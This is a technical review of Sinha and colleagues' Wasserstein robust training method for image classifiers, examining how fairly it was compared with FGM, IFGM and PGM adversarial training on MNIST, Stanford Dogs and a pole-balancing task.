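WRM fixes the price of moving an image and lets the attacker decide how much to buy. With straight-line losses, each image moves $g_i/(2\gamma)$, so the root-mean-square distance is

$$\delta=\frac{G}{2\gamma},\qquad G=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

For any one network, $\gamma$ corresponds to a budget. But $G$ changes with every weight update, so the budget for a fixed $\gamma$ changes too. The next table compares a fixed penalty of 1 with a fixed budget of 1.118 on the two earlier images.

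| Gradient norms | Distance at γ = 1 | Rise in loss at γ = 1 | γ needed for a distance of 1.118 | Rise in loss at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 2.236 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.118 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.559 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

When training halves the gradients, an attacker with a fixed budget does half as much damage, but one with a fixed penalty does only a quarter as much, because it also moves the images half as far. WRM's attacker therefore gets weaker as the network gets smoother, so someone who chooses $\gamma$ before training does not know how strong the attacker will be at the end.

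The effect is large in trained networks. When Sinha and colleagues attacked their ERM, FGM, IFGM, PGM and WRM networks on MNIST with the same penalties, the average squared distance the images moved differed by orders of magnitude between networks and was smallest for WRM. They reasonably take the small distance as a sign that the WRM network's loss is more stable around the images, but the differences also mean that one value of $\gamma$ corresponds to a very different budget for each network.

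To give the other methods a comparable limit, they trained WRM first, measured its achieved robustness $\hat\rho$, and set $\varepsilon^2=\hat\rho$. In the two-image example, this sets the pointwise attacker's limit to the 1.118 used above. They could not do the same in a reinforcement-learning task, where a program learns to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, because the radius kept changing with the program's behavior. For that task, they compared WRM only with ordinary training.

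Staib and Jegelka object that no formula gives the penalty $\gamma$ for a desired budget $\rho$, but one can still search for it. The derivative of the dual objective $\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_Q[\phi_\gamma]$ with respect to $\gamma$ is $\rho$ minus the average squared distance moved, so training could lower $\gamma$ when the images move less than the budget allows and raise it when they move more. But lowering $\gamma$ too far may make the inner problem nonconcave, and Sinha and colleagues gave up a prescribed budget to avoid this. With a fixed penalty, training can also perturb each image separately, whereas under a shared budget the distance one image may move depends on the gradients of all the others.

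Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, make the case for a fixed budget. A fixed penalty, they argue, may be optimal for some budget, but nothing guarantees that it is even close to optimal for the budget the user wants. Their method estimates $G$ from a random tenth of the training set before each batch and keeps a running average. It then gives the batch a budget of

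$$\delta_B=\delta\,\frac{G_B}{G},$$

where $G_B$ is the root-mean-square gradient norm within the batch. If each of the two images were its own batch, the budgets would be 1.118 × 1 / 2.236 = 0.5 and 1.118 × 3 / 2.236 = 1.5, the same distances as before. The batches add up to the intended total only if the weights stay still during a pass through the data, so in practice the budget is approximate.

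It is less clear how much a fixed budget improves the trained network. The closest test is in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns a different kind of distributional robustness. The attacker there changes how much weight each adversarial example gets, and a multiplier similar to $\gamma$ controls how far those weights can shift. Solving for the best multiplier at every training step made the language model Mistral-7B substantially more robust than keeping the multiplier fixed. This suggests that a fixed budget helps, but a better choice of fixed multiplier might have narrowed the gap, and the result may not carry over to attacks that move images in pixel space.

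### One image or a whole stream

An attacker who submits a single altered photograph to a classifier can't offset a large change to it with smaller changes to other images. A limit on each image is the natural model of this attacker, especially if a person might look at the photograph and notice the change, because a low average across images doesn't make a large change to one of them harder to see.

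A limit on the average also lets the attacker make large changes to a few images. At 0.10 on the scaled Euclidean axis for MNIST, the radius is 0.92 and the average squared distance is 0.85. The attacker could leave 91% of the images alone and move the other 9% by 3.03 each, which is the distance between the closest pair of different digits that Risse and colleagues found. Some of those images might then show another digit. The transport cost does not allow the label to change, so correctly identifying the new digit would count as an error.

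A limit on the average is easier to justify when the attacker controls many inputs. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who intercepts the data passing from a self-driving car's sensors to its control system. Each altered input adds to the risk of detection, so the attacker picks the few that are easiest to attack. With a limit on each image, by contrast, the attacker can alter every image without added penalty.

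Even this attacker doesn't quite fit the Wasserstein ball. Mladenovic and colleagues limit both the number of inputs the attacker may alter and the size of each alteration. The attacker must also decide about each input as it passes, without seeing the later ones. Their algorithm first watches part of the stream and lists the most promising inputs, one for each attack it is allowed. It then attacks any later input that looks at least as promising as the weakest on the list, updating the list each time, until it has no attacks left. With two attacks allowed in a long stream, it achieves on average at least 42.7% of what an attacker who could see the whole stream in advance would. The distributional attacker in Bai and colleagues' 2023 paper has full foresight because it knows both the network and the distribution of the data. A defense against such an attacker is cautious, but it may lose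 accuracy by guarding against attacks nobody could carry out.

Images may also change without an attacker, for example because of a new camera or a different group of writers. Some will then change more than others, so a limit on the average makes more sense than a strict limit on each. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies this idea to networks that trade to offset financial risk. Each price path can move a different distance, and only the average distance is limited. Presumably the concern is that future prices as a whole will differ from the training data, and no single path has to look unaltered.

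WRM doesn't require a stream of images, because its penalty applies to each image separately. If larger changes take steadily more effort or risk, an attacker with one image would solve the same problem as WRM's inner search. But WRM doesn't set a firm limit on how much that image can change. Whether a penalty or a firm limit is more realistic depends on whether detection gets gradually more likely as the change grows or becomes nearly certain past some point.

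Bai and colleagues expect users to care about robustness to both pointwise and distributional attacks. Their 2025 paper gives a training objective that includes both, but they judge it too computationally demanding to use. Instead, they start with networks that already resist pointwise attacks and briefly train them further against distributional ones.

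## The head-to-head experiments on MNIST and Stanford Dogs

Sinha and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in October 2017 and presented it at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2018. The conference version reports experiments on points in the plane, MNIST and a pole-balancing task. In May 2020 they released an extended version with a fourth author, Riccardo Volpi, which keeps those experiments and adds photographs of dogs.

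| Experiment | Version | Penalty γ | Reported result for WRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | 2018 | 2 | Boundary further out than those of ERM and FGM |
| MNIST, main training budget | 2018 | 0.37 | Lowest error under PGM in both norms |
| MNIST, larger training budget | 2018 | 0.18 | Smaller differences between methods |
| Balancing a pole | 2018 | Not given | Longer balancing than with ordinary training |
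| Dogs, attacks on network features | 2020 | 100,000 | No ranking in the text |
| Dogs, attacks on pixels | 2020 | 1 | "Competitive" |

### Points inside and outside a circle

The points in the plane come from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each direction. A circle of radius √2, or about 1.41, separates the two classes. Sinha and colleagues removed every point between 1.09 and 1.84 from the circle's center, about 37% of the total, which leaves an empty ring between the classes. Of the remaining points, 70% are in the inner class.

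WRM's search took 15 gradient steps, with a step size of 1/√t for step t. The only other adversarial method was Euclidean FGM, with a budget matched to WRM's achieved robustness.

Any closed curve inside the empty ring separates the classes perfectly, so accuracy on unperturbed points can't show which boundary is best. The best boundary leaves the most room on the side where an attacker could push the most points across. Here, a thin strip along the inner edge of the ring holds about 1.8 times as many points as an equally thin strip along the outer edge, so a robust boundary should run closer to the outer class. It should also be a circle, since the distribution is the same in every direction.

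WRM pushed the boundary further out than ERM and FGM did with both ReLU and ELU activations, but only its ELU boundary was nearly circular. The evidence is pictures of a few boundaries, with no error rates under attack. The comparison also omits IFGM and PGM, either of which might have produced a nearly circular boundary too.

### How the MNIST comparison worked

The MNIST network has three convolutional layers, which slide filters of 8 × 8, 6 × 6 and 5 × 5 pixels across the image. ELU activations follow these layers, and a final fully connected layer produces the ten scores. Sinha and colleagues trained the network with ERM, with WRM at γ = 0.37, and with FGM, IFGM and PGM at a Euclidean budget matched to WRM's achieved robustness. They note that most work on adversarial training uses the infinity norm. A Euclidean budget encourages the attacker to concentrate on the pixels that matter most,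 and they consider it reasonable in most scenarios to defend against this weaker attacker.

They tested all five networks against FGM, IFGM and PGM attacks in both the Euclidean and the infinity norm, which gives six plots of error against budget. The infinity-norm plots show how well each network resists a kind of perturbation not used in its training.

### The printed PGM formula

The PGM formula printed in both versions of the paper centers the allowed region on the current image $x^t$ instead of the original one. At each step, the attacker adds $\alpha_t\Delta$ to $x^t$, where $\Delta$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, and then projects the result onto that region, which has radius $\varepsilon$. A step with $\alpha_t\le1$ already ends inside the region, so the projection would do nothing, and 15 steps could move the image by up to $15\varepsilon$.

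Both the definition that follows the formula and the error rates suggest a misprint. In the 2020 version, a WRM network had only 11.2% error under infinity-norm PGM at a budget of 0.05. If the region moved with the image, 15 full-length steps could change each pixel by 0.75, which is more than enough to turn every digit into the same solid gray, and the error would probably be much higher. This argument is weaker if the steps were short, because both formulas produce the same perturbation when the steps add up to no more than $\varepsilon$. The paper doesn't give PGM's step sizes.

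A misprint is therefore the most likely explanation, though only the experiments' code could confirm it. If the code did follow the printed formula with long steps, the test attacks were stronger than the plots' axes indicate, and the PGM network trained on larger perturbations than the others.

### The main MNIST result

All five networks classified more than 99% of the 10,000 ordinary test images correctly. At these training budgets, training for robustness barely reduced this accuracy, and the networks differed only in how they performed under attack.

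Under PGM attacks, all four adversarially trained networks had lower error than ERM, and WRM had the lowest error in both norms. Sinha and colleagues report the same pattern under FGM and IFGM attacks. The Euclidean PGM result is the most impressive because the PGM network had trained on that attack and still did worse than WRM. WRM also kept its advantage under infinity-norm attacks, although its training penalty used Euclidean distance.

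FGM training worked here too, at least well enough to beat ERM under a 15-step attack. The FGSM-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 0% accuracy under PGM, but they trained it with an infinity-norm budget of 0.3, which allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4. Sinha and colleagues used a training budget within the range of their main Euclidean plot, so it was at most 2.3. At such short distances, one step can find perturbations nearly as harmful as those found in 15.

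The size of WRM's lead is harder to determine, because the paper plots these results on a logarithmic axis without a table of error rates and doesn't report how much the curves vary between training runs. The closest printed numbers come from the 2020 version, where Sinha and colleagues give errors of 48.4% at an infinity-norm budget of 0.10 and 91.6% at 0.15 for a WRM network with γ = 1, while ERM was wrong on every image at both budgets. That network isn't one of those in the main comparison, since its penalty was almost three times as large and it mislabeled 1.5% of ordinary images. The numbers suggest that WRM's protection on MNIST fades quickly as the budget grows, at least at that penalty, but they don't cover FGM, IFGM or PGM training.

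### How far an attacker moves the images

Sinha and colleagues measured how stable the loss was around the test images by attacking all five networks with WRM's search. They varied the attack penalty $\gamma_{\text{adv}}$ and recorded the average squared distance the images moved.

They call this average the distance to adversarial examples. Despite the name, a smaller value is better, because the search stops early when the loss is flat. Over short distances, a network with gradients ten times smaller would have an average squared distance a hundred times smaller.

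WRM had the smallest distance, and the five networks ranked in nearly the same order at every attack penalty. Sinha and colleagues conclude that WRM defends against gradient-based attacks by shrinking the gradients near ordinary images. The measurement supports the part about smaller gradients, but a small gradient at an image does not rule out a harmful perturbation further away.

The horizontal axis shows $9.21/\gamma_{\text{adv}}$ and runs from 0 to 80. The training penalty is at 25, and the smallest attack penalty is 9.21 / 80 = 0.12, about a third as large. The vertical axis extends to 10,000. Two MNIST images with all pixels between 0 and 1 can't have a squared distance above 784, so any values near the top of the axis would mean the search had moved pixels outside that range. The distances for the less stable networks may therefore describe inputs that are no longer valid images.

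Sinha and colleagues also give visual evidence about the loss surface. They took an image of an 8 and lowered the attack penalty until each network misclassified it. The ERM, FGM and WRM networks labeled their perturbed images as 3, the IFGM network as 2 and the PGM network as 0. They thought WRM's mistakes looked reasonable because the perturbed image had started to resemble the new digit. They saw this resemblance for WRM with other digits too, but less consistently, if at all, for the other methods.

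If this holds for most images, it is an advantage, because a person could notice an attack that has to make an 8 look something like a 3 before the network fails. But the paper shows only a small set of examples. The researchers judged these themselves and did not measure how often other people would agree with a network's mistaken label. The attack was also the one WRM had trained against.

### Larger training budgets

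Halving the penalty to γ = 0.02 × 9.21 = 0.18 makes WRM's training perturbations larger. Sinha and colleagues repeated the comparison at this penalty, again matching the budgets of the other methods, and extended both test axes to 0.4. On the Euclidean axis, this is 3.7 in pixel units, more than the 3.03 between the closest pair of different digits that Risse and colleagues found. On the infinity-norm axis, every pixel can change by up to 0.4.

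The differences between the methods were less apparent in this experiment. The researchers connect this to WRM losing its guarantee at the lower penalty. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because FGM, IFGM and PGM also trained on larger perturbations this time, which might have helped them more than they helped WRM.

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained WRM networks at a range of penalties and attacked them with the same WRM attack. Error rose smoothly when the attack was stronger than the one used in training. Lowering the training penalty reduced the error with diminishing returns, which they attribute to the difficulty of the inner problem at small penalties.

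### Rivals trained in the infinity norm

All the methods so far trained with Euclidean perturbations, while most researchers who use FGM or PGM train with the infinity norm. Sinha and colleagues therefore also compared the usual Euclidean WRM with infinity-norm versions of FGM, IFGM and PGM. To choose a budget, they took WRM's perturbation of each training image, found the pixel that had changed most, and averaged that change over all the images:

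$$\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_i\|\hat x_i-x_i\|_\infty.$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is WRM's perturbed version of the training image $x_i$. This rule produces fairly large budgets because WRM's search mostly changes a few influential pixels. Suppose it changes only 50 pixels, by 0.13 each, for a Euclidean length of 0.92. An infinity-norm attacker with a budget of 0.13 can change all 784 pixels by that amount, for a length of 3.6, so the other methods would train on perturbations up to four times as long as WRM's.

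At the smaller training budget, WRM only matched the other methods. At the larger training budget, the results depended on the strength of the attack:

| Test images | WRM compared with infinity-norm FGM, IFGM and PGM |
|---|---|
| No attack | Lower error |
| Small perturbations, either norm | Lower error |
| Large perturbations, Euclidean norm | Higher error |
| Large perturbations, infinity norm | Higher error, by a wider margin |

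The error curves cross, so neither side is more robust overall. The other methods were somewhat less accurate on ordinary images and did better under large attacks, which is also what one would expect if they had trained against a stronger attacker. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training budget from that of the method.

Sinha and colleagues read the result as support for WRM at moderate levels of robustness, where its theory applies, and their abstract likewise limits the claim to "imperceptible perturbations". They also question whether the large infinity-norm attacks that WRM loses to are worth defending against, because such attacks can make an image unrecognizable to people. That objection is fair for the largest budgets, but it is weaker for MNIST at budgets around 0.2 or 0.3, where people can often still read the digit.

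### WRM with an infinity-norm cost

The remaining combination is WRM with the squared infinity norm as its transport cost. Ordinary gradient ascent works badly here because at each step the penalty pulls back only the pixel that has moved furthest, or a few if they are tied, while the loss gradient pushes all the others further out.

Sinha and colleagues use a proximal algorithm, which handles the loss with a gradient step and the penalty with a separate correction. For a penalty $\gamma$ and step size $\eta$, each round has two parts:

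1. Move the image by $\eta$ times the loss gradient, and let $u$ be its total change from the original.
2. Reduce every entry of $u$ larger in size than a threshold $\beta$ to exactly $\beta$, keeping its sign.

The threshold is the solution of

$$\sum_{j:\,|u_j|>\beta}\big(|u_j|-\beta\big)=2\gamma\eta\,\beta.$$

The left side is the total amount that the second part cuts off. A larger penalty lowers the threshold, so more gets cut. If $k$ pixels are above the threshold, then $\beta$ is the sum of their absolute changes divided by $k+2\gamma\eta$. For example, suppose three pixels change by 0.30, −0.25 and 0.10, and $2\gamma\eta=0.5$. The first two exceed the threshold, which is 0.55 / 2.5 = 0.22, so the new changes are 0.22, −0.22 and 0.10.

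The paper's final formula for $\beta$ mistakenly divides by $1+2\gamma\eta k$, which would give 0.275 in this example. The proof contains the correct equation, and the two formulas agree only when $k=1$ or $2\gamma\eta=1$. Implementing the printed formula with a small step size would allow larger perturbations than the penalty justifies.

When most pixels reach the threshold, the result looks like a sign step of size $\beta$ from the original image. The sign of each pixel's change depends on all the movement so far, whereas iterated FGSM uses only the sign of the latest gradient. The threshold also adapts to the image, while FGSM uses the same budget for every image.

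Sinha and colleagues compared this version of WRM with infinity-norm FGM, IFGM and PGM at both training budgets and found trends similar to those for Euclidean WRM. Matching the cost to the attack's norm therefore did not remove WRM's weakness at large budgets, so the choice of norm alone probably doesn't explain it. However, the search used with this cost is only a heuristic, and a better search might have improved WRM's results.

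### Balancing a pole

The last experiment in the conference version is a reinforcement-learning task in which a program balances a pole on a cart. An episode ends after 400 steps or when the pole falls too far or the cart travels too far. During robust training, the simulator computes the pole's next position, and the method replaces it with a worse one, subject to a penalty for the distance between them. Training on the worse position prepares the program for motion that the simulator does not predict exactly.

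Sinha and colleagues tested the trained programs on poles with different physical properties. The numbers are average episode lengths over 1,000 trials:

| Test condition | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original pole | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both programs reached 400 steps in all three easier conditions (a lighter pole, a longer pole and weaker gravity). The robust program also learned faster on the original pole. The researchers suggest that the perturbed positions made it explore more.

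These are the clearest numerical gains in the paper, and the task suits a distributional method because the physics changes without anyone designing an attack. But the gains don't help rank the four kinds of adversarial training, since the only baseline was ordinary training.

### Dogs in feature space

In the 2020 version, Sinha and colleagues tried a more realistic task than MNIST, recognizing 120 dog breeds in the Stanford Dogs collection. They used 2,000 training photographs, or about 17 per breed, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. They started with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet.

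Only the first of the two set-ups satisfied the proved curvature limit. A fixed ResNet-50 turned each photograph into a 7 × 7 × 2,048 block of features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A new classifier on top had a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, an ELU activation and a layer with one output per breed. The attacker could change the 100,352 feature values but not the photograph.

The penalty of 100,000 was more than 100 times the curvature limit of 822.5, so the inner problem was strongly concave for every input. The search took 20 steps. The loss minus the penalty, averaged over the training images, leveled off during the first pass through the data. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had solved the inner problem.

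The reported step size of 10 doesn't fit the convergence shown in the plot. At γ = 100,000, the penalty pulls each feature back toward its starting value at a rate of 200,000 times its distance from that value. With a step size of 10, each step would overshoot the starting value by a factor of about two million. Plain gradient ascent needs a step size below about 0.00001 here, so the code presumably rescaled the step or the penalty in a way the paper doesn't describe.

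A penalty this large permits only tiny perturbations. If the gradient had a length of 10, the search would move the features by a total distance of 0.00005. The infinity-norm PGM attacks in the test were also small, with budgets from 0.0001 to 0.001 per feature. The error axes run from 30% to 100% for these attacks and from 70% to 95% for WRM attacks, so the task was much harder than MNIST for every method.

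Sinha and colleagues present the error curves without stating which method did best. The experiment shows that WRM can run on a classifier of realistic size with a penalty that meets the proved limit. It offers less assurance about attacks on photographs, because a small change to the pixels may cause a large change in ResNet-50's features, and the guarantee covers only the steps after those features are computed.

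### Dogs in pixel space

In the second experiment, Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned all of ResNet-50 on Stanford Dogs, with WRM perturbing the pixels at γ = 1. They matched the other methods' budgets as they had on MNIST, and tested the networks with infinity-norm PGM and WRM's own attack.

They describe WRM as "competitive" with the other methods over the full range of perturbations. This is a weaker claim than the one for MNIST, where WRM had the lowest error under PGM in both norms. The plot for WRM attacks covers penalties from 1,000 down to 1. Its error axis runs from 34% to 48%, so the methods can have differed by at most 14 percentage points under that attack, even at the strongest setting.

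The PGM results are harder to interpret because the budget axis runs from 0 to 1 and the paper doesn't give its units. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 1 could replace any photograph with any other, and a classifier could do no better than guess even at budgets well below that. If they range from 0 to 255, the strongest attack changes each pixel by at most one brightness level, far less than the 8 levels usual in tests on CIFAR-10.

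## Whether the methods were compared on equal terms

On the main MNIST plots, WRM had the lowest error curve under PGM in both norms. Concluding from this that WRM is the more robust training method takes several assumptions about the comparison:

1. All the methods trained against attackers of about the same strength.
2. The choice of norm does not favor one method.
3. The researchers tuned every method equally well.
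4. The ranking would be the same with another training run, another network or another set of images.

It also takes a test attack that finds most of each network's mistakes, but a comparison can be unfair even with a perfect attack.

### Matching a budget to a penalty

WRM penalizes the size of a perturbation, while the other three methods cap it at $\varepsilon$, so Sinha and colleagues needed a rule for matching the cap to the penalty. They set $\varepsilon^2=\hat\rho$, the average squared distance that WRM moved the training images. This choice is reasonable because it makes the root-mean-square distance about the same for all four methods. Euclidean FGM moves every image by exactly $\varepsilon$, apart from any clipping of pixels, and PGM usually ends at or near the edge of its allowed region.

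$\sqrt{\hat\rho}$ is the root-mean-square perturbation distance for WRM but the maximum distance for the other methods. Suppose WRM moves 90% of the images by 0.5 and the other 10% by 2.5. The average squared distance is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 6.25 = 0.85, so the other methods get a limit of 0.92. WRM then trains on some perturbations 2.7 times as long as any used to train the PGM network. But PGM's perturbations are nearly twice as long as WRM's on 90% of the images, and its average distance over all images is 0.92, compared with 0.70 for WRM.

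WRM makes its largest perturbations to the images where the loss is steepest, which are often ones the network already gets wrong or nearly wrong. Training on them might push the decision boundary away from the data where it is closest, or it might waste effort on images that no network could classify robustly. It isn't obvious which effect matters more. Sinha and colleagues report only the average squared distance, so we don't know how much the size of WRM's perturbations varied across images.

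The timing of the measurement may also matter. The other methods' budget came from $\hat\rho$, measured on the finished WRM network, but at a fixed penalty WRM's perturbations shrink whenever the loss gradients do. If the loss were linear, then at the main MNIST penalty of 0.37, a fall in the root-mean-square gradient norm from 2 to 0.68 would shrink WRM's typical perturbation from 2.7 to 0.92. The other methods would train at 0.92 throughout. WRM would then have trained against larger perturbations than the other methods for part of its training, and by flattening the loss it would have lowered their budget. The direction of this effect is a guess, since gradients can also be small at the very start of training. A plot of WRM's average distance over the course of training would settle it.

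### Matching across norms

The conversion is harder when the other methods train in the infinity norm. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a direct comparison "is not immediate". To convert, they take the largest pixel change in each of WRM's Euclidean perturbations and average these values over the training images.

This rule averages the sizes directly, while the Euclidean rule averages their squares and takes the square root. In the example above, direct averaging would have given 0.70 instead of 0.92. If the largest pixel changes were as uneven as the distances in that example, this rule set the infinity-norm budget about a quarter lower than the Euclidean rule would have.

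A bigger difficulty is deciding what to equalize. If WRM changes 50 pixels by 0.13 each, as in the earlier example, matching the largest pixel change gives the other methods a budget of 0.13, while matching the Euclidean length of 0.92 gives them 0.92 / 28 = 0.033. Both rules are defensible, but their budgets differ by a factor of about four.

Sinha and colleagues chose the rule that gives the larger budget, so the other methods were not trained against a weak attacker. But a larger training budget tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images and under small attacks, where WRM did better than the other methods. With a budget four times smaller, those methods would probably have done better there and worse under large attacks. The error curves may therefore cross as much because of the conversion rule as because of the training methods.

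### A sweep instead of a conversion

A fairer experiment would avoid the conversion altogether:

1. Train each method at perhaps eight strengths, varying $\varepsilon$ for FGM, IFGM and PGM and $\gamma$ for WRM.
2. Use held-out images to choose the learning rate and other settings separately for each method.
3. Measure each network's error on ordinary test images and under the same attacks.
4. For each attack budget, compare the methods at strengths where their errors on ordinary images are equal.

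If a method had merely trained against a stronger attacker, it would usually be less accurate on ordinary images, and the comparison would take that into account.

Sinha and colleagues trained WRM at many penalties but trained FGM, IFGM and PGM at only two strengths. They tested some of those WRM networks with WRM's own attack and others with infinity-norm PGM. A PGM network with a somewhat larger training budget might have matched WRM at the right-hand end of the main plots. The experiment with larger training budgets gives some support to this, because the methods were harder to tell apart there.

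Staib and Jegelka also compared the methods unevenly on MNIST, where IFGM training came out ahead. They tried nine penalties for WRM, but varying only one method's strength can't show how well the others would do at their best strengths.

MNIST is also a poor dataset for matching accuracy on ordinary images, because small gains in robustness reduce that accuracy by almost nothing. In the 2020 experiments, WRM at $\gamma=1$ was far more robust than ERM but mislabeled the same share of ordinary images. With 10,000 test images and an error rate of about 1%, sampling alone gives a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so accuracies of 99.1% and 99.3% are hard to tell apart. A useful sweep would have to continue until accuracy on ordinary images clearly fell, or use harder images such as those in CIFAR-10.

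### Robustness in one norm and in another

The main MNIST comparison uses the same norms for every method. All four were trained with Euclidean perturbations and tested against both Euclidean and infinity-norm attacks. But someone worried about infinity-norm attacks would normally train FGM or PGM in that norm. How much this matters depends on whether robustness in one norm carries over to the other.

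Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a separate MNIST network with PGM for each norm. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, did this too, using the same network design, and also trained networks on CIFAR-10. Both groups tested with several attacks, including some that do not use gradients, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack in the given norm.

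| Source and images | Infinity and Euclidean budgets | Norm used in training | Accuracy, infinity-norm attacks | Accuracy, Euclidean attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST | 0.3 and 2 | Infinity | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| | | Euclidean | 0.4% | 71.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 and 2 | Infinity | 90.3% | 13.6% |
| | | Euclidean | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 and 0.5 | Infinity | 50.7% | 57.3% |
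| | | Euclidean | 28.3% | 61.6% |

On MNIST, training against attacks in one norm gives almost no protection against attacks in the other. Tramèr and Boneh's infinity-norm network did only slightly better under Euclidean attacks than an ordinarily trained network, which had 8.5% accuracy under them. On CIFAR-10, infinity-norm training gave most of the protection that Euclidean training gave against Euclidean attacks, and Euclidean training gave about half the protection that infinity-norm training gave against infinity-norm attacks.

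The difference between the budgets explains part of the failure on MNIST. An infinity-norm budget of 0.3 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, about four times the Euclidean budget of 2. But the CIFAR-10 budgets differ by a similar factor. Each image has 3,072 values, so an infinity-norm budget of 0.03 allows a Euclidean length of up to 0.03 × √3072 = 1.66, more than three times the Euclidean budget of 0.5.

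Tramèr and Boneh found another cause in the first layer of their infinity-norm MNIST network, which had learned filters that almost ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, so an attacker who can change each pixel by only 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above this threshold. But a Euclidean attacker with a budget of 2 can raise 25 black pixels to 0.4, which is above it. The threshold also leaves gradient attacks with little gradient to use, and the network appeared to have 78.1% accuracy when tested with Euclidean PGM alone. Photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, so this defense would not work nearly as well on them.

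Tramèr and Boneh also prove that the two kinds of robustness can conflict however the network is trained. Their artificial data have two labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. One strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals the label. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. With $d=784$ and $\eta=3/28\approx0.11$, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sign of the sum of all the weak features gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

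An infinity-norm attacker with a budget of $2\eta\approx0.21$ can shift every weak feature so that together they indicate the wrong label. Another attacker can flip the strong feature by changing it by 2. After the first attack, an example labeled 1 has the same distribution as an example labeled −1 after the second attack. In both, the strong feature typically indicates 1 and the weak features indicate −1. Any prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%.

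Tramèr and Boneh state this result for the infinity norm and the 1-norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. The argument also applies to a Euclidean budget of 2, because flipping the strong feature changes only one number. A classifier can withstand either attack alone: one that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by the infinity-norm attack, and one that uses only the sum of the weak features keeps 84% accuracy under any Euclidean attack of length 2. Real images may not behave like this, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the conflict is milder there.

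Much of WRM's weakness under large infinity-norm attacks may come from training in the Euclidean norm. In the 2020 experiments, WRM at $\gamma=1$ had an error of 99.4% at an infinity-norm budget of 0.20, but Euclidean PGM training also fails almost completely at 0.3. The norm probably isn't the whole explanation, since WRM with an infinity-norm cost showed similar trends to the Euclidean version.

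### Attacks in several norms at once

A test could avoid favoring one norm by counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under attacks in every norm tested. Tramèr and Boneh did this on MNIST for the infinity norm, the Euclidean norm and the 1-norm, with budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10. Their network trained against infinity-norm attacks had 6.8% accuracy under this test, and the one trained against Euclidean attacks had 0.4%. Training on perturbed images from all three attacks gave 49.9% accuracy, and training on only the worst of the three for each image gave 52.4%.

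Maini and colleagues combined the three norms in a single search. At each step, their method computes a projected step in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The resulting MNIST network had 58.4% accuracy against all three attacks together and 98.3% on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, the same method reached 47.0%.

Neither group tested WRM. Their numbers are also several years old, and newer CIFAR-10 classifiers do better. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested one that was trained against infinity-norm attacks, and it was 70.3% accurate against Euclidean attacks with a budget of 0.5. Maini and colleagues got 61.6% by training in the Euclidean norm itself, though the test attacks were different. Robustness across norms on photographs has evidently improved, at least for the best networks.

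### How small is imperceptible?

WRM loses the comparison under large infinity-norm attacks, but Sinha and colleagues designed it for perturbations too small to notice. They argue that these large attacks can "render images indiscernible to human eyes". If they are right, a classifier that fails under such attacks could still be useful.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) criticizes Sinha and colleagues for using a weaker threat model than Mądry and colleagues, and says that the imperceptible perturbations "were not well defined". The threat model is weaker in the size of its perturbations, but not in its use of a Wasserstein ball, since a distributional attacker is at least as strong as a pointwise one at the same radius and in the same pixel norm. The second criticism is harder to answer, because Sinha and colleagues don't give a threshold for what people can notice. The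 threshold matters a great deal, since WRM's error at $\gamma=1$ rises about eightfold between infinity-norm budgets of 0.05 and 0.15.

Their main infinity-norm plot stops at 0.2, short of the customary MNIST budget of 0.3. People can usually see a change of 0.3 per pixel, but they can often still read the digit. Whether 0.3 is too large therefore depends on whether the limit is meant to keep the attack unnoticed or only to keep the true label unchanged.

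In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini uses the second standard. He objects to infinity-norm budgets of 0.6 because they let an attacker turn any image solid gray, and to budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10 partly because people often can't classify the resulting images. By that standard, a budget of 0.3 is fair on MNIST but far too large on CIFAR-10.

The stricter standard makes sense when a person checks the images, and WRM's results at small budgets are then the relevant ones. But an attacker has no need to be subtle when a machine reads thousands of digits unsupervised, so the large-budget results still matter there. The reply is a good reason to limit the claim for WRM to small perturbations, as Sinha and colleagues do.

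### Equal settings and equal tuning

Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same network, and every iterative method 15 steps. The same settings can suit one method better than another, so sharing them doesn't make the tuning equal. The team chose ELU activations because WRM's theory needs a smooth loss, and they report no search for the best step size, training length or network for PGM.

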